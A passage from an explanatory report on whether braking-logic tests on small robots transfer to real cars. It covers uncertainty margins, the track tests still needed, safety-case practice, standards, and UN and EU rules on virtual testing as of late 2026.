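Adding the four uncertainties gives 2.7 m, so the argument barely holds. Simple addition is safer here because old brake fluid could both delay and weaken the brakes, and a constant error in the rig's delay does not average out. Some engineers would instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, which is reasonable for independent random errors and would give 1.6 m, leaving a margin of more than a metre. The argument fails on a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², where braking takes 4 m more than at 8 m/s².

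What the robot supports is therefore a much longer sentence than the original claim:

*On a straight, level, dry road, at 20 to 50 km/h, release 3 of the braking logic requests full braking early enough to avoid a stationary car, provided that the car is on the object list from at least 25 m away, the brakes take hold within 0.4 seconds and the deceleration reaches 7.5 m/s².*

Even this assumes that the production computer runs the logic on time and that the robot's object list has errors like the car's. The laboratory can check the computer on a hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench. The following track tests are still needed:

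- **Detection.** The car approaches a soft target at several speeds, with its production sensors. The target must be on the object list at 25 m or more, and the list's errors must be no larger than those on the robot.
- **Braking.** A tester requests full braking from a laptop at 20, 35 and 50 km/h, with cold and warm brakes and with an empty and a loaded car. The delay and deceleration must stay within the limits in the claim.
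- **The whole chain.** The car drives at the soft target at 50 km/h with everything connected. The braking request should come at about 19 m.
- **A predicted collision.** The target becomes visible only 14 m ahead. By calculation, the car should hit it at 20 km/h or more.

If the car in the whole-chain test requests braking at 17 m, it may still stop in time, since it needs only 16.2 m under good conditions. But the tester should count the result against the transfer argument, because the prediction from the robot tests was 19 m and something delayed the request by about 0.14 seconds. If the car unexpectedly stops in the 14 m test, the outcome is good, but the calculation was wrong. If these tests confirm the predictions, the laboratory has begun to establish a validated range and can use the robot for variations that would take too long on the track.

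### Are failures worth more than passes?

Many testers regard a robot mainly as a tool for finding faults. A pass is evidence about a car only if all five premises hold, whereas a failure can reveal a fault in the code directly. If the product's own logic releases the brake too early on a robot, it contains a path that leads to an early release, regardless of how the robot's tyres compare with a car's.

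This view is limited by the possibility of spurious failures, where the logic fails only because the rig gives it inputs that it would never receive in a car. The evidence from earlier comparisons is mixed. In the tests by Sohail and colleagues, simulated failures recurred on the real robot far more often than simulated passes did, but in the track study by Fremont and colleagues, simulated passes recurred more often. Neither study compared a small robot with a car.

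A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rate of spurious failures matters. Suppose the car has a 10% chance of failing a scenario, and the robot test detects 70% of such faults but also fails 10% of the time when the car is fine. A failure on the robot raises the probability of a real fault from 10% to 44%, and a pass lowers it to 3.6%. The robot's failure is therefore more likely to be spurious than real, although it is well worth investigating. If the robot gave a spurious failure only 1% of the time, a failure would raise the probability of a real fault to 89%.

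The laboratory can find out which kind of failure it is by recording everything that reached the logic during the failed run and replaying it on the production computer. If the fault appears again, an engineer still has to check whether the car's sensors and brakes could ever produce that sequence of inputs. The engineer can often do this using recordings made in a car, without another crash test.

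A wrong answer can make the real car worse, not just waste a few weeks. Suppose a shiny laboratory floor causes unwanted braking, so the developers make the logic wait for two more lidar scans. The fault existed only in the laboratory, but at ten scans a second, a real car at 50 km/h now travels 2.8 m farther before it brakes.

### Writing the safety case before the tests

A transfer argument is normally one branch of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until a test or an analysis can support each of them. Engineers often draw this as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. The transfer argument connects the robot runs at the bottom of the tree to a higher claim about the car.

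In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) discuss when engineers should write this argument. In their experience, many people in the car industry leave it until all the other work is done. They cite earlier work warning that an argument written this late tends to follow whatever evidence exists, a bias that has contributed to severe incidents in aviation. A robot laboratory can easily introduce the same bias. If it has 10,000 runs with stationary boxes and none with a crossing child, an argument written afterwards will mostly cover stationary boxes.

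Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the argument together with the system. They adopt three stages from the safety researcher Tim Kelly: a preliminary version once the system's requirements exist, an interim version after the first design and tests, and an operational version with complete evidence before the system goes into service. Robot tests fit best into the interim version, because engineers can still change the design or the test plan at that point if they find a gap in the argument.

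The "requirements" in their approach apply to the process of writing the argument, not to the car. Under the requirements drawn from the literature, the process must show how the argument evolves during development, how it matures through revisions, and how engineers monitor and update it once the vehicles are on the road. Further requirements came from experts. They illustrate the process with an argument about an automated vehicle that reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but an illustration cannot show that arguments written this way are more often correct. The advice is still sensible for robot tests. In the worked example above, following it would have led the laboratory to measure the car's brake delay before spending a month on the robot's tracker.

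### What four standards ask of robot evidence

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, engineers who test software outside its target environment should analyse the differences and use them to plan further tests in the target. This is close to the premises about listing and limiting differences, and it means that tests on a robot are not enough by themselves. Engineers who want to skip another check because of the rig's results also have to consider whether a fault in the rig's software could hide an error in the product.

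Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that exist even when nothing is broken, requires evidence about both known and unknown dangerous scenarios, and engineers must justify why each test method suits its purpose. Tests on a robot can help with known scenarios. For unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, which laboratory tests cannot replace.

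The other two standards concern automated driving and do not apply directly to an emergency brake in an ordinary car. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. According to a draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, a system that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over needs about as much real-world driving as current driver-supervised systems. The draft therefore did not suggest replacing road tests with laboratory work, even for the more automated system.

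UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, centres the assessment on the safety case and sets no list of tests to pass. Developers may use a robot, but they have to explain why its results support the claim and what could make those results wrong. According to a comparison that Loba and colleagues cite, developers can read UL 4600 as an instruction to build the product on the safety case, and ISO 26262 as leaving the case until just before release. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 allows engineers to return to earlier steps, so habit explains much of the contrast.

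### What the rules accept in late 2026

UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars, traditionally relied on track tests, but the UN's vehicle regulators have been changing it to permit virtual testing as an alternative. GlobalAutoRegs lists the change as adopted for the original version and the 01 series of the regulation, but still under formal review for the current 02 series, so a manufacturer should check the latest text. A similar change for trucks and buses passed the responsible working party in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2025).

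The UN agreement behind these regulations allows virtual testing only if the manufacturer validates the model against physical tests and proves that the results are comparable. A robot laboratory that has never tested a car cannot meet this requirement.

The regulators are also working on common rules for virtual testing in all vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that most participants at a workshop in May 2026 wanted to base these rules on the new regulation for automated driving, and that virtual testing was to remain an alternative to physical testing. According to a later status report at GlobalAutoRegs, the experts still had to agree on levels of credibility, the qualifications that authorities need, and uncertainties and safety margins. So there is no official answer yet to how much distance a tester should subtract in a table like the one above.

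The regulation for automated driving is the most detailed of the new rules. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN body adopted a first global framework on 24 June 2026. The framework has two texts because countries belong to two agreements. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to put into their own law. The other is a UN Regulation, expected to become No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations notified member countries of the UN Regulation on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so in early December 2026 it is not yet in force.

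According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new rules require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, document a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the drafts reached the UN's vehicle forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. An authority can still check the manufacturer's claims, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists demonstrations, audits and further tests among its options. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission says in a proposed explanation of the text that an authority's own confirmatory tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.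 A guidance document with more detail on credibility was still a draft in May 2026. The responsible working party was to receive a refined version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The UN's earlier guidelines for validating automated driving explain what credibility means. An assessor considers five properties of a simulation, which a robot laboratory can apply to its rig:

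- **Capability:** what the rig can test, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces measurements from the car.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and programs are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits this function and these driving conditions.

A mixed rig fits this scheme reasonably well, but the scheme has no category for scale models. Accuracy is the hard part to establish for a scale model, because reproducing the robot's own behaviour perfectly does not show that the results transfer to the road.

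The European Union has binding rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. According to its introduction, it sets criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has written technical guidance for assessors.

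The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March, added technical requirements and test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It limits such cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object to which the car will react, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria. At 30 km/h, the car in the earlier example stops in 6.8 m. Because speeds are low and distances are short, this use is the closest to what a robot laboratory can reproduce. However, the prescribed scenarios include ramps and objects hidden behind bends, which a flat laboratory floor lacks.

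ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), published on 7 October, describes how to qualify a virtual test environment. According to the scope text ISO published at the draft stage, the scheme may extend to HiL and vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) tests, so it is probably the best match for a mixed rig. The scheme does not validate individual sensor or vehicle models, and qualifying the environment does not show whether the driving system is safe.

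Euro NCAP's virtual testing started with crash protection, where simulations show how occupants move in a side impact. For AEB, its pre-2026 protocols instead had the manufacturer predict the car's result in every test condition, and an independent laboratory repeated a random selection on the track. If the car did worse than predicted, a correction factor lowered the score for the other conditions too.

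### The case for and against wider acceptance

Supporters of wider acceptance can point out that full-size tests are no longer the only evidence the rules allow. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London argues that the new UN framework makes simulation an essential part of the safety case. As London describes the draft, manufacturers must document their tools' limits, assumptions and errors, and explain any difference between simulated and real results. The draft sets no fixed level of realism, because the quality required depends on the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, and so has an interest in this reading. But matching quality to risk is reasonable, and it would let tests on a mobile robot support a modest claim about braking logic.

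An authority that accepts a SiL test of braking logic seems to have little reason to refuse the same test with a robot's real delays and noise added, provided the laboratory has measured them. Some dangerous situations are impractical to repeat hundreds of times with a car, so without robot tests there may be no physical evidence about them.

Opponents have the stronger case on whether robot tests can replace track tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that physical driving on a small platform "does not by itself establish transfer to full-size vehicles", and hardly anyone has tested that transfer. A robot looks more convincing than a computer model because it visibly moves and stops, so an assessor may trust it more than its accuracy justifies. The manufacturer usually chooses the rig, the scenarios and the runs to report, so an authority needs experts to notice what is missing. Regulators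 have not agreed what qualifications those experts should have.

People may also mistake approval for proof of safety. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". If even a full set of virtual, track and road tests does not settle whether an automated driving system is safe, a few runs with a model car cannot do so.

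Both sides could accept a version of Euro NCAP's spot checks. The laboratory would submit its robot predictions for a large set of scenarios before any track test, and the authority would randomly choose which ones to repeat with the car. This would keep the manufacturer from influencing the selection and would produce the comparison data that are missing now. It would take a fairly large number of checks. If the track tests confirm ten randomly chosen predictions of a pass, up to about a quarter of the remaining ones could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 confirmed passes, and the laboratory would have to pay for all of those track tests.
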